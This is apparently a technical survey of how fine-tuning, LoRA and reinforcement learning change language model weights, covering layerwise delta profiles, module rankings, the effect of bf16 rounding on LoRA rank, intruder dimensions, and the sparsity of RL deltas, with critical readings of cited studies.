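A layer's activations depend on its own weights and on those of every layer before it. Suppose training makes each layer shift the model's main vector by the same amount, in unrelated directions. After 16 layers the total shift is √16 = 4 times the shift after one layer, although no layer changed more than another. (The main vector usually grows with depth too, which offsets part of this.)

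In Qwen2.5-3B, the relative weight change between the base and instruct versions is only 0.01 to 0.02 in every layer. Wang replaced the instruct version's layers with those of the base and measured how much each layer amplified the resulting difference in activations. The amplification factor stayed between 0.7 and 2.2 in the interior layers but spiked at the first layer and in the last six of the 36.

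### Billa's fine-tuning runs

Billa carried out 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, most of them transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and the OPT and Pythia families. Billa ran the same 290 inputs through each model before and after training and recorded the activations at seven depths. At each depth, Billa centred the two sets of activations, scaled them to equal norm and rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining distance is 0 if the sets match and close to √2 (about 1.41) if they are unrelated. A straight line fitted to the seven distances has a positive slope if the change tends to grow towards the output.

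The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training methods in the main comparison, and the one exception had a slope of −0.03. It was also positive in every run on the larger OPT and Pythia models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.22 for next-token training. Slopes were usually steeper for objectives that differ more from pretraining.

The 190 runs used five training setups, two of which were designed to change the upper layers more than the lower ones. One gave each layer a learning rate 5 percent lower than that of the layer above it, and the other froze the lower half of the model. The slopes were also positive when every layer had the same learning rate, so these choices don't explain the result.

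The fitted slope can be positive even when the distance doesn't rise steadily with depth. In one Pythia-160M run, the distance was 0.13 at the lowest depth, about 1.2 throughout the middle and 0.57 at the output. The slope was still 0.42, one of the higher values for that model.

The runs with frozen layers show most clearly that a layer's activations can change when its weights don't. BERT's frozen layers have a weight delta of exactly zero. But when Billa continued training BERT on its original objective, the activations a tenth of the way up the network changed by 0.058 with those layers frozen, compared with 0.066 in the standard run, presumably because the embeddings below them were still changing.

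### What happens when every layer takes equal steps

Later layers are closer to the loss, so the activation slope might simply come from larger weight updates there. To test this, Billa rescaled the update to each layer after every optimiser step so that

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

where W holds all the layer's weights and ΔW is the update from that one step. The rescaling keeps the direction of the update and changes only its size. If uneven update sizes caused the whole slope, it should disappear.

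The results depended on the model's design and the training objective. Llama and Qwen2.5 use sequential blocks, in which the MLP receives the result of the attention step, whereas in a parallel block attention and the MLP read the same input. The SimCSE and Barlow Twins objectives train the vector for a whole text instead of word prediction. The table gives the slope with standard training, followed by the slope with equal steps.

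| Model | Blocks | Predicting words | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
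| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.22 → 0.10 | | |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.17 → 0.27 | | |

Among the five small models, the slope mostly survived in those with sequential blocks and mostly collapsed in those with parallel ones. The order is reversed in the two larger models for next-token training, so block design alone doesn't explain the difference. Billa suggests that SimCSE and Barlow Twins produce almost no gradient in the early layers of models like GPT-2, and that forcing a full-sized step there mostly amplifies noise. This fits the activations in OPT-125M's SimCSE run, where the distance at the lowest depth rose from 0.009 with standard training to 1.19 with equal steps, close to the value for unrelated activations.

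The control also changed how much the models' weights changed overall. The runs lasted about 15,600 steps, so even if successive steps pointed in unrelated directions, the final relative change would be about 0.001 × √15,600, or 12 percent. Most of the instruct models Wang measured changed by less than 5 percent. Some of the collapsed slopes may therefore reflect very heavy training of the early layers as well as the removal of an uneven pattern.

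The cases where the slope persisted are the most useful for interpreting a delta profile, because they show that activation change can rise towards the output even when every layer's weights are updated in steps of the same relative size. None of Billa's runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the paper doesn't report a profile of the final weight differences.

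### Weight profiles of released models

Larger gradients in later layers may not produce larger weight changes, because the size of AdamW's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. With one learning rate for the whole model, weights in all layers take steps of similar absolute size. The relative change is then larger where the base weights are smaller or where successive steps point in more similar directions.

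Wang compared gradient size with weight change across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and found almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.12. The gradients came from running the base model on 12 general texts, which may differ from Google's fine-tuning data, so this is only weak evidence.

None of the profiles Wang describes shows relative change rising steadily towards the output. Wang calls the profiles of Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the Qwen2.5 models uniform because the change is small in every layer. Mistral's profile is fairly uneven relative to its own average, though. Its highest layer is at about 0.01, which is 1.7 times its average of 0.006, while the highest layer of Llama-3.1-8B is only 1.1 times that model's average. Dividing each layer's value by the model's average makes it easier to compare the shapes of two profiles.

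Gemma-2-2B shouldn't serve as a standard example of a model that changes most in its middle layers until someone recomputes its relative changes. Wang reports a relative change of 0.057 to 0.064 for blocks 5 to 14 (counting from 0), falling to 0.022 near the output. But the same paper reports that 1 − cosine rises with depth, from an average of 0.0007 in blocks 0 to 11 to 0.0011 in blocks 12 to 25. Given the lowest cosine reported for any late module, a block with an average of 0.0011 must have an average relative change of at least 0.03. The value of 0.022 is therefore too low, unless Wang divided by the sum of the two norms here, as some other results in the paper suggest.

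Llama-3.2-1B's first and last layers changed slightly more than the others. The largest change in any layer was 0.17, compared with an average of 0.156. The layers differed much more in their effect on predictions. Replacing the first layer with the base model's raised the next-token loss by only about 0.15 nats, while replacing the last layer raised it by 2.8.

Ordinary instruct models can therefore change by about the same amount in every layer, or somewhat more in the first and last layers. None of these eight models has a layer that changed by several times the model's average, although eight is a small sample.

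### Reading a 40-layer profile

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, measured weight changes in all 40 layers of a chess model built on Qwen3-14B. Such measurements depend on which two versions of the model are compared, so this has to be checked before setting them against other results. Kshirsagar trained the model with LoRA throughout and compared the adapter before and after 150 steps of GRPO. The measured changes therefore describe a short stage of reinforcement learning and can't serve as a reference for full SFT from the base model.

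Kshirsagar's paper reports each layer's energy, the squared Frobenius norm of its delta. The 40 layers have matrices of the same shapes, so each would account for 2.5 percent of the total if all changed equally. Kshirsagar found broadly similar shares across layers, with a mild rise in the deepest third. Squaring exaggerates the differences between layers, so a layer with a 10 percent larger RMS change has 21 percent more energy.

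Because the modules' matrices differ in size, the table compares each module's share of the energy with its share of the weights in the seven modules. The last column is the square root of their ratio, which gives the module's RMS change as a multiple of the RMS change over all seven.

| Module | Share of energy | Share of weights | RMS change, overall = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 56.5% | 27.0% | 1.45 |
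| Up | 18.7% | 27.0% | 0.83 |
| Down | 10.9% | 27.0% | 0.64 |
| Query | 7.6% | 7.9% | 0.98 |
| Output | 4.1% | 7.9% | 0.72 |
| Key | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.90 |
| Value | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.75 |

The RMS change in the MLP is only about 1.2 times that in attention. Kshirsagar concludes that the change is concentrated in the MLP, which holds 86 percent of the energy, but the MLP also holds 81 percent of the weights. The gate projection still stands out after correcting for the number of weights. The down projection ranks third by energy but has the smallest RMS change.

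Averages over a module can also hide a single unusual matrix. Of the 280 matrices, the down projection of layer 19 changed the most. Its share of the total energy must therefore be at least 1.4 percent, the average for a gate matrix, and more than five times the average for a down projection.

### Why studies rank the modules differently

Cao, Wu and colleagues (*Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, 2025) found that MLP deltas had consistently larger norms than attention deltas in post-trained Llama and Qwen models. They infer that much of what a model learns in post-training is stored in the MLP. However, they don't mention correcting for the number of weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three MLP matrices have 4.2 times as many weights as the four attention matrices. If every weight changed by the same amount, the combined norm of the MLP delta would be about twice that of the attention delta (√4.2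 ≈ 2).

Other studies used different measures and found different modules at the top.

| Source | Measure | Which modules stood out | Effect of matrix size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Norm of the delta | MLP above attention | May explain the ranking |
| Kshirsagar | Energy of the delta | MLP, especially gate | Explains most of the MLP's share, but not gate's |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | Share of rows above a threshold of mean absolute change | Attention in the first and last layers for language training, a different pattern for mathematics | Little, because the measure averages over entries |
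| Shao and Wu | L2 norm of the delta | Output projection in reasoning models | Works against the finding |
| He and Cao | Ratio of singular values | Output projection in reasoning models | None, because the ratio compares each matrix with its own base |

Bandarkar and colleagues (2024) found a contrast between language and mathematics training that matrix size probably doesn't explain, since both models are fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B. The two maps use different thresholds, but the contrast suggests that one clean fine-tune can be a poor reference for another trained on different data.

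### The output projection in reasoning models

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, compared DeepSeek's distilled R1 models with their bases. In the models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the output projection of attention changed more than any other module. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the norm of its change was at least twice that of the next module. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the pattern was less clear, and the output projection came second.

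Matrix size makes this result more striking. In Qwen2.5-14B, each MLP matrix has 2.7 times as many weights as the output projection. If the L2 norm in the paper is the Frobenius norm, the output projection's RMS change was at least 2 × √2.7, or 3.3 times, that of any MLP matrix. (For a matrix, the same name can also mean the largest singular value, which would make the comparison with the other studies less direct.)

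This is hard to reconcile with the ranking by Cao and colleagues, who also included distilled R1 models. If they combined all the matrices in each block, both results can hold as long as the output projection changes less than about √3 (1.7) times as much as each MLP matrix. If it changed twice as much, the attention delta would have a larger norm than the MLP delta.

He and Cao found a matching anomaly in the distilled models. The singular values of the output projection grew more, relative to the base, than those of the other modules, which did not happen in ordinary instruct models. They suggest using this to recognise reasoning models. However, both papers rely on DeepSeek's distilled models, so both measure the same training runs. The pattern could come from training on long reasoning texts in general or from DeepSeek's recipe, and a model trained to reason with reinforcement learning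 might not show it.

Shao and Wu also noticed that the distribution of relative changes in individual weights, (w′ − w)/w, had two peaks in the output projection and one elsewhere. They limited the ratios to between −1 and 1 for the plot. If they did this by setting values outside that range to −1 or 1, that alone could produce two peaks for a matrix with many large ratios.

The paper's main claim is that the output projection is largely responsible for reasoning. Replacing only the output projections in the 1.5-billion-parameter base model with those from its distilled version raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 6.7 to 20 percent. The full distilled model scored 23.3 percent. Replacing the query, key and value projections or the MLP instead gave 0 percent. But the improvement amounts to four problems, and larger models didn't benefit from the same replacement.

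In another experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples with different modules frozen in different runs. The embedding, output head and normalisation weights were trainable in every run.

| Other trainable modules | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| Output projection | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| All attention projections | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
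| All modules | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training the output projection recovered much of the benefit of full fine-tuning, though less of it on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Shao and Wu didn't train another module of similar size alone, such as the query projection, so the experiment doesn't show that the output projection is special. It is still reasonable to expect a large change in the output projection of a model described as a distilled version of R1.

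### How far one module can exceed the average

Wang checked whether averaging over a layer hides a module with a much larger change. For three models, Wang reports the average relative change, the average relative change of each layer's most changed module, and the largest relative change in the whole model.

| Model | Average | Most changed module per layer | Largest anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
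| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.016 | 0.024 (1.5×) | 0.029 (1.8×) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.007 | 0.014 (2.0×) | 0.018 (2.6×) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.122 | 0.182 (1.5×) | 0.192 (1.6×) |

Wang says that the most changed module is consistently 1.5 times the average and that the largest value is never more than 1.8 times the average. The row for Qwen2.5-3B contradicts both statements by more than rounding can explain.

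Small vectors may explain part of the gap between the most changed matrix and the average, because Wang's averages count each vector as much as a full matrix. Each layer of Mistral or Llama has seven matrices and two normalisation vectors. If the vectors didn't change and the matrices all changed equally, each matrix would change by 9/7, or about 1.3, times the average. Qwen2.5 also has three bias vectors per layer, which makes the ratio 12/7, or about 1.7. If the vectors barely changed and Wang's averages include Qwen's biases, the most changed matrix exceeds the average for matrices alone by only about 17 percent in all three models.

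In a profile that includes only matrices, a module that changes twice as much as its layer's average would be more unusual than it appears from Wang's figures. The output projection in the distilled R1 models is an exception, and its cause is known and harmless.

### Normalisation weights, biases, embeddings and the output head

Almost all the small vectors change at least slightly in released instruct models, as the byte-by-byte comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed. Normalisation weights are often large compared with other weights, so bf16 stores them coarsely, in steps of 0.004 just below 1 and 0.008 just above it. A light fine-tune can therefore leave many of these weights unchanged and change the others by 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Gemma models store these weights as offsets from 1, so computing a relative change requires adding 1 first.

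Each normalisation weight scales one channel before it enters several matrices. Raising the weight by 1 percent has the same effect as raising the matching columns of the query, key and value matrices by 1 percent. To include this effect in a profile, one can multiply the normalisation weights into those matrices in both models before subtracting. Shao and Wu found that the normalisation weights differed more between base and distilled versions in larger models. They suspected that this difference was why transplanting the output projection alone stopped working, but transplanting the normalisation weights as well didn't help.

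Neither Wang's layer profiles nor the module rankings above cover the embedding or the output head, but the way training works gives some idea of what to expect. An embedding row receives a gradient only when its token appears in the training text, so a short fine-tune should change the rows for common words and chat formatting and leave the rows for tokens that never appear unchanged. Weight decay acts on every row, but a total shrinkage of 0.15 percent, as in the earlier SFT example, is too small to change a bf16 value.

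Unlike the input embedding, the output head receives some gradient in every row at every position, because raising the probability of one token lowers that of all the others. If the model uses the same matrix for the embedding and the output head, that matrix's delta should look like that of an output head. In a model with separate matrices, large changes to the embedding rows of rare tokens would be unexpected after fine-tuning on ordinary text, so those tokens are worth looking up.

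## What LoRA leaves in merged weights

LoRA is the only common training method whose delta has a form known in advance. Each targeted matrix changes by (α/r)BA, which has rank at most r, and every other weight is identical to the base checkpoint. Both properties are easy to check in a float32 file, but most merged checkpoints are in bf16, and rounding makes the low rank harder to see.

### Untargeted weights

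The exact zeros in a delta profile show which modules the trainer targeted. If someone adapted only the query and value projections of Llama-3.1-8B, at most 64 of its 291 arrays can differ from the base, and the other 227 must be identical. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in practice, reports that after RL with LoRA, the embedding, output head and normalisation weights were bit-for-bit the same as the base's, while full fine-tuning had changed them.

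If a module's delta is zero in every layer, the trainer almost certainly didn't target it. A delta that is zero in only one layer may come from an update so small that rounding erased it.

Some exceptions are harmless. A trainer can also apply LoRA to the embedding, or retrain a full copy of it alongside the adapter. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, also rescales whole columns or rows of each targeted matrix, so its merged delta isn't low-rank.

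Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *LISA* that under LoRA the embedding or output head often had a norm hundreds of times larger than those of the layers between them. Their formula averages the norm of the weights themselves without measuring how far they moved, so this result doesn't show that LoRA changed the embedding or output head more than the other layers.

### Counting the rank

In a float32 file, a targeted matrix's delta has at most r singular values of ordinary size, and the rest are several orders of magnitude smaller. To find the drop, one can divide each singular value by the next and look for the largest ratio. A trainer usually sets one r for the whole adapter, so finding the same number of large singular values in every changed matrix is much stronger evidence of LoRA than finding it in one.

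*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) uses this gap to estimate LoRA ranks even when the base model is missing. Subtracting one LoRA fine-tune from another of the same base cancels the base weights and leaves the difference between the two adapters, whose rank is at most the sum of the adapters' ranks. For example, if the pairwise differences between three fine-tunes have ranks 24, 40 and 48, the smallest adapter ranks that fit are 8, 16 and 32. The method recovered the true ranks in every case the paper tested.

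The matrices A and B can't be recovered from a merged file. *W2T* (2026) points out that replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, for any invertible r × r matrix G, leaves the product BA unchanged. The constant α can't be recovered either, because merging multiplies it into the product. Only the delta's singular values and their corresponding subspaces are well defined.

### How bf16 hides the rank

Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with weights near 0.02, where neighbouring bf16 values are 0.000122 apart. The base is already in bf16, so only the merged weights need rounding. If the updates are large compared with the spacing, the rounding errors are spread evenly over one step and have a standard deviation of

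0.000122 / √12 = 0.000035

The noise edge, the largest singular value that these rounding errors alone would produce, is 0.000035 × (64 + 64) = 0.0045. Rounding gives the delta thousands of small singular values up to about that level, so its exact rank looks full. The adapter's r singular values still exceed the edge if the update was large enough.

A weight stays the same if its update is smaller than half a spacing, which is 0.00006 here. The table shows how this affects a rank-16 update with 16 equally strong directions, assuming that the update's entries follow a bell curve and all the base weights are near 0.02.

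| RMS of trained update | Relative change | Entries that change | 16 strongest singular values | Noise edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1.5% | 84% | 0.31 | 0.0045 |
| 0.00005 | 0.25% | 22% | 0.05 | 0.0044 |
| 0.00002 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

The rank is obvious in the first two rows. In the last row, the 16 values barely clear the edge, and the weaker directions of a real adapter would disappear below it. The number of values above the edge is therefore a lower limit on r. (Real matrices also contain many smaller weights, which bf16 stores more finely, so somewhat more of a light update survives.)

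*Sol-H3* (2026) examined a LoRA adapter for a video generator and found that 86.1 to 94.4 percent of the non-zero updates in six projections rounded back to the original weights. Computing the merge in float32 doesn't prevent this rounding if the result is then saved in bf16. So a low fraction of changed weights is not evidence that a model was trained without LoRA.

To confirm an estimate of r, one can remove the r strongest directions from the delta and measure the RMS of the remainder. For the first row, it should be about 0.000035. A much larger value means that something besides one adapter and bf16 rounding changed the matrix. One common cause is a merge into a base that the trainer had compressed to 4 bits, because the compression errors then become part of the delta.

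### The rank of full fine-tuning deltas

The exact rank of a weight delta can't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning in bf16. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found that the deltas of two fully fine-tuned models were full-rank or close to it, apart from one token embedding. The query deltas of gemma-2b-it, for example, had ranks 2 to 9 below the maximum of 2,048. Rounding could also make the delta of a merged LoRA matrix full-rank or close to it.

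The share of energy in the leading directions is more informative. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on code and counted how many directions held 90 percent of each delta's energy. At the earliest checkpoint they analysed, after 0.25 billion tokens, the number for full fine-tuning was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank. It rose with further training, and was higher in the MLP than in attention and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

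They analysed only continued pretraining and warn that instruction tuning might give lower ranks. Altaf's SFT delta needed 54 percent of its directions to reach 90 percent, which suggests that the contrast with LoRA also holds for instruction tuning.

### Intruder dimensions

The low rank of a LoRA delta can also affect the leading singular vectors of the merged matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruder dimensions, leading singular vectors unlike any in the base, in three groups of models:

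| Base model | Training data | LoRA ranks |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Six text classification tasks | 1 to 64 |
| LLaMA-7B | Instructions | 16 and 64 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Code or mathematics | 16 to 2,048 |

Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, the LLaMA2 models had intruders at LoRA ranks up to 256, and the RoBERTa models had them consistently up to rank 16. A LLaMA2 model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced one, even with a lenient similarity threshold of 0.6 to 0.9. The difference shrinks when weaker singular vectors are included, and for one code dataset, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave very similar counts beyond the top ten.

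Models with more intruders also forgot more, meaning that their loss on pretraining text rose more. To test whether the intruders caused this, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix:

W′ + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σ is the intruder's strength, u and v are its directions, and λ is the share of the intruder that remains. The table shows the change in task accuracy and the change in the loss increase that fine-tuning caused.

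| Model | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics, rank 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics, rank 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, entailment, rank 1 | 0.3 | −8.3% | −14.5% |

Scaling down intruders reduced forgetting in every case, but the loss of accuracy was small only when the scaling was mild or the rank was high. In a control experiment, scaling down a base singular vector of similar strength increased forgetting, as one would expect if the base model uses that vector. A closer control would scale down an equally large part of the LoRA update that is not an intruder. This would test whether forgetting depends on the intruder's unfamiliar direction or only on the size of the update.

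### How strong an update must be to create an intruder

Xie and Alanwar used the singular values of the base matrix to derive the strength at which an intruder should appear. Suppose training adds a single direction of strength θ to a square matrix W with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The new matrix's singular values satisfy an exact equation that depends on how much the added direction overlaps with each of W's singular vectors.

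If the added direction is random, its overlaps are all about equal in size and have random signs. The terms that depend on the signs cancel, and the equation reduces to

φ(λ) = 1/θ, where φ(z) = average of z/(z² − σᵢ²)

An intruder needs a solution λ above σ₁, the largest singular value of the base. In that range φ falls steadily as z grows, so a solution exists only if 1/θ is no larger than the value of φ just above σ₁. The critical strength is therefore

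θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀)

with z₀ slightly larger than σ₁. (For a matrix that isn't square, φ² becomes φ(cφ + (1 − c)/z), where c is the shorter side divided by the longer.) Dividing θ̄ by the strength of the adapter's leading direction gives

s* = θ̄ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA))

This is the factor by which the adapter must be scaled for an intruder to appear. If it is below 1, the merged matrix should already contain an intruder.

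If W were pure noise with an RMS of 0.02, its largest singular value would be 2.56 and the critical strength would be 1.28. The 16 directions of strength 0.31 in the rounding example would be far too weak to create an intruder, although each is almost 70 times the noise edge of the delta. Finding no intruders is therefore poor evidence that a model was not trained with LoRA.

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven base models. They added each adapter at 25 strengths and recorded the strength at which the first intruder appeared in each matrix, for a total of 9,840 scans. The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured strength in 82.2 percent of the scans. Assigning every matrix the median measured strength for its adapter did slightly better, at 83 percent, though that requires running the scans first. Using σ₁ as the critical strength scored only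 71 percent but ranked the matrices slightly better than the formula did (a correlation of 0.72 against 0.66).

The critical strength also depends on z₀. In a typical matrix of five of the base models, moving z₀ from 0.01 to 3 percent above σ₁ changed the critical strength by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, about as much as the test's tolerance.

At the adapters' actual strength, the formula did better at separating matrices with intruders from those without. It ranked a matrix with an intruder above one without in 89 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also predicted the strength to within a factor of two for 81 percent of the matrices in six adapters that other people had trained. Averaging two versions of the formula, one of which ignores isolated large singular values, raised that share to 99.7 percent. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing the results for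 their own adapters but not for those six, so the result on the six is a fair test.

They also ran something close to the missing control, scaling up either the matrices predicted to be past the threshold or those predicted to be below it, and adding the same total norm either way. In a Mistral adapter, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the matrices past the threshold and to 39 when they scaled those below it. For Qwen and Llama adapters, the damage differed only by a factor of about 1.5. Crossing the threshold probably contributes to forgetting, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

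### The size of LoRA deltas

Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in the same study. The strongest direction reached a median of 0.5 percent of the critical strength in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Xie and Alanwar explain this by how widely the delta spreads, with participation ratios of about 385 and 345. Spreading alone can't account for the gap. At a participation ratio of 385, the strongest direction has at least 1/√385, or 5 percent, of the delta's norm. Packing the whole delta into one direction would make it at most 20 times stronger, not the 200 times needed. The full fine-tuning deltas were therefore probably much smaller than the LoRA deltas that did cross. (Another possible reason is that the measurement left out the base's leading directions.)

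Other papers have found that LoRA changes weights less than full fine-tuning does. In *What Broke & Why*, LoRA's total change after RL was about a seventh of full fine-tuning's. In *NormTune*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long reasoning examples and summed the absolute changes in all seven modules of each layer. Rank-256 LoRA changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, with the largest gap in the early layers. On commonsense questions and long government reports, rank-8 LoRA showed no such shortfall in the early layers.

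Li, Hu and colleagues also found that the most changed layer moved about six times as much as the least changed one under both methods, so ordinary reasoning training can change layers quite unevenly. Their remedy, a higher learning rate for layers that have changed little, evens out the changes and improves accuracy.

These studies used different tasks, measures and learning rates, so the size of a delta is a poor way to tell LoRA from full fine-tuning.

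### Rank, scaling and learning rate

The rank limit holds whatever the other settings, but the strength of the directions depends on them. Shuttleworth and colleagues derive the first update under plain gradient descent as

ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

where η is the learning rate, G the gradient for the full matrix and A₀ the random starting value of A. Doubling α would make this first step four times as large. With AdamW, which largely ignores the size of the gradient, it would only double it.

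Many trainers set α = 2r, which keeps the factor α/r at 2 for every rank. The size of the model's change then depends little on r. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained Gemma-2-9B this way at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. The average shift in activations at layer 38 was 321, 345, 321 and 331, respectively. Xie and Alanwar's weight measurements roughly agree. As the rank of their Mistral adapters increased from 8 to 256, the size of the leading direction rose only from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median threshold.

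With α fixed at 8, LoRA's scaling factor α/r shrinks as the rank r grows. RoBERTa models trained this way had intruder dimensions at every rank. The rsLoRA variant uses α/√r instead. At rank 64 with α = 128, its scaling factor is 16 rather than 2, so two models whose cards list the same rank and α can have very different updates.

Learning rate strongly affects how many matrices have intruders. When Xie and Alanwar halved the rate for a rank-256 Mistral adapter, the share fell from 91 to 27 percent. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA worked best at rates about ten times those for full fine-tuning. The base model matters as much as the learning rate. At the same rank, Xie and Alanwar's standard recipe produced no intruders in OLMo-2-7B, but it produced them in 8 to 17 percent of matrices in Qwen and Llama.

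A trained delta can also use far fewer directions than its rank allows. In Kshirsagar's chess model, the difference between the rank-16 adapters before and after RL could have a rank of up to 32 in each matrix, but in the down projection of layer 19, one direction held 89.2 percent of the energy.

### Stacked, merged and extracted adapters

When a trainer merges an adapter and then trains another on the result, the deltas and their rank limits add, so two rank-16 stages leave a delta of rank at most 32. Each save in bf16 adds rounding errors, which can erase most of a small adapter update when it is merged. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging after each, and found that every task added new intruder dimensions. Over this sequence, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, although it had forgotten less after a single task.

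When a merge only adds or averages adapters trained separately from the same base, their ranks also add up. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) combined eight rank-16 adapters for a vision model. Plain addition gave a delta of rank 128. TIES, a merging method that first deletes the smallest entries of each delta, gave an average rank of 766 out of a possible 768, because deleting individual entries destroys the low-rank structure. A merge of only LoRA adapters can therefore produce a delta of nearly full rank, even without rounding.

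A checkpoint can also have the low-rank signature without having been trained with LoRA. *PHLoRA* (2025) converts a full fine-tune into an adapter by keeping only the r strongest directions of its delta, which gives the closest possible matrix of rank r. Merging that adapter into the base produces a checkpoint with the signature. Some direct edits to a model's weights are low-rank too.

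## What RLHF and other reinforcement learning leave

Reinforcement learning (RL) can change every weight in a model, but in the saved file most weights usually keep exactly the values they had before the run. SFT usually changes nearly all of them. The papers that report this difference disagree about its cause. The cause determines when the delta of an ordinary RL model will look like that of an SFT model.

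### Public checkpoints before and after training

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after training with seven methods. They call all seven RL, but DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO learn offline, from a fixed collection of rated answers. Only PPO, GRPO and PRIME (which adds rewards for the steps of an answer) train on answers the current model writes, known as on-policy training. Six of the ten models in the main comparison were trained offline.

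In these ten models, 68.5 to 96.0 percent of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6 to 15 percent in three SFT models. An ORPO model in the appendix, mistral-orpo-alpha, is below the ten models' range at 53 percent. These figures use the looser tolerance of 0.00001, and the table adds the appendix's results for the stricter 0.00000001.

| Method | Training answers | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
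|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (2 models) | Fixed data | 81–95% | 76–88% |
| KTO (1) | Fixed data | 96% | 72% |
| ORPO (2) | Fixed data | 53–77% | 50–73% |
| SimPO (4) | Fixed data | 76–91% | 59–79% |
| GRPO (1) | The model's own | 69% | 68% |
| PPO (1) | The model's own | 81% | 52% |
| PRIME (1) | The model's own | 77% | 75% |

The offline and on-policy methods overlap, so the changed fraction can't show which of the two a developer used.

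DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from its V3 base for about 8,000 steps, and 86 percent of the weights stayed the same by the looser test. DeepSeek released both models in an 8-bit format with much coarser steps than bf16, which may have hidden many changes.

In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, nearly all the matrices had similar shares of unchanged weights. The normalisation weights hardly changed, which fits the coarse spacing of bf16 values near 1. At the learning rate of 0.0000005 that the team used in its own DPO and PRIME runs, a weight just below 1 would need about 4,000 updates in the same direction before its saved value changed.

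### How a delta can be both sparse and full-rank

In four of the models, the deltas had 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum possible rank. A sparse delta can have high rank because rank is the number of independent directions, not the number of non-zero entries. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 delta with non-zero entries all along its diagonal and nowhere else has full rank, although only 0.02 percent of its entries changed. If 5 percent of the entries changed at scattered positions, each row would contain about 205 changes, and it is very unlikely that any row would be an exact linear combination of the others.

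The saved delta can also have full rank when the trained update does not. In the earlier example, training moves every weight by 0.00002. If all the moves have the same sign, the update has rank one, but only weights smaller than about 0.008 change in the saved file. Those weights are scattered over the matrix, so the saved delta is sparse and has nearly full rank.

Exact rank doesn't distinguish RL from SFT either. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of why models forget less under RL than under SFT, found full-rank deltas for every training method it compared.

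### A recount with a test suited to bf16

Using their test for identical bf16 values, Zhu and colleagues found that RL left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for SFT. The lowest RL percentages came from two versions of NV-ProRL, a model trained for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of tasks.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of why RL models are hard to merge, again uses a tolerance of 0.00001. The choice of tolerance makes a large difference for the same checkpoints. Wu, Li and colleagues report 77 percent unchanged weights for DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and 70 percent for DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, while Zhu and colleagues report 54 and 46 percent.

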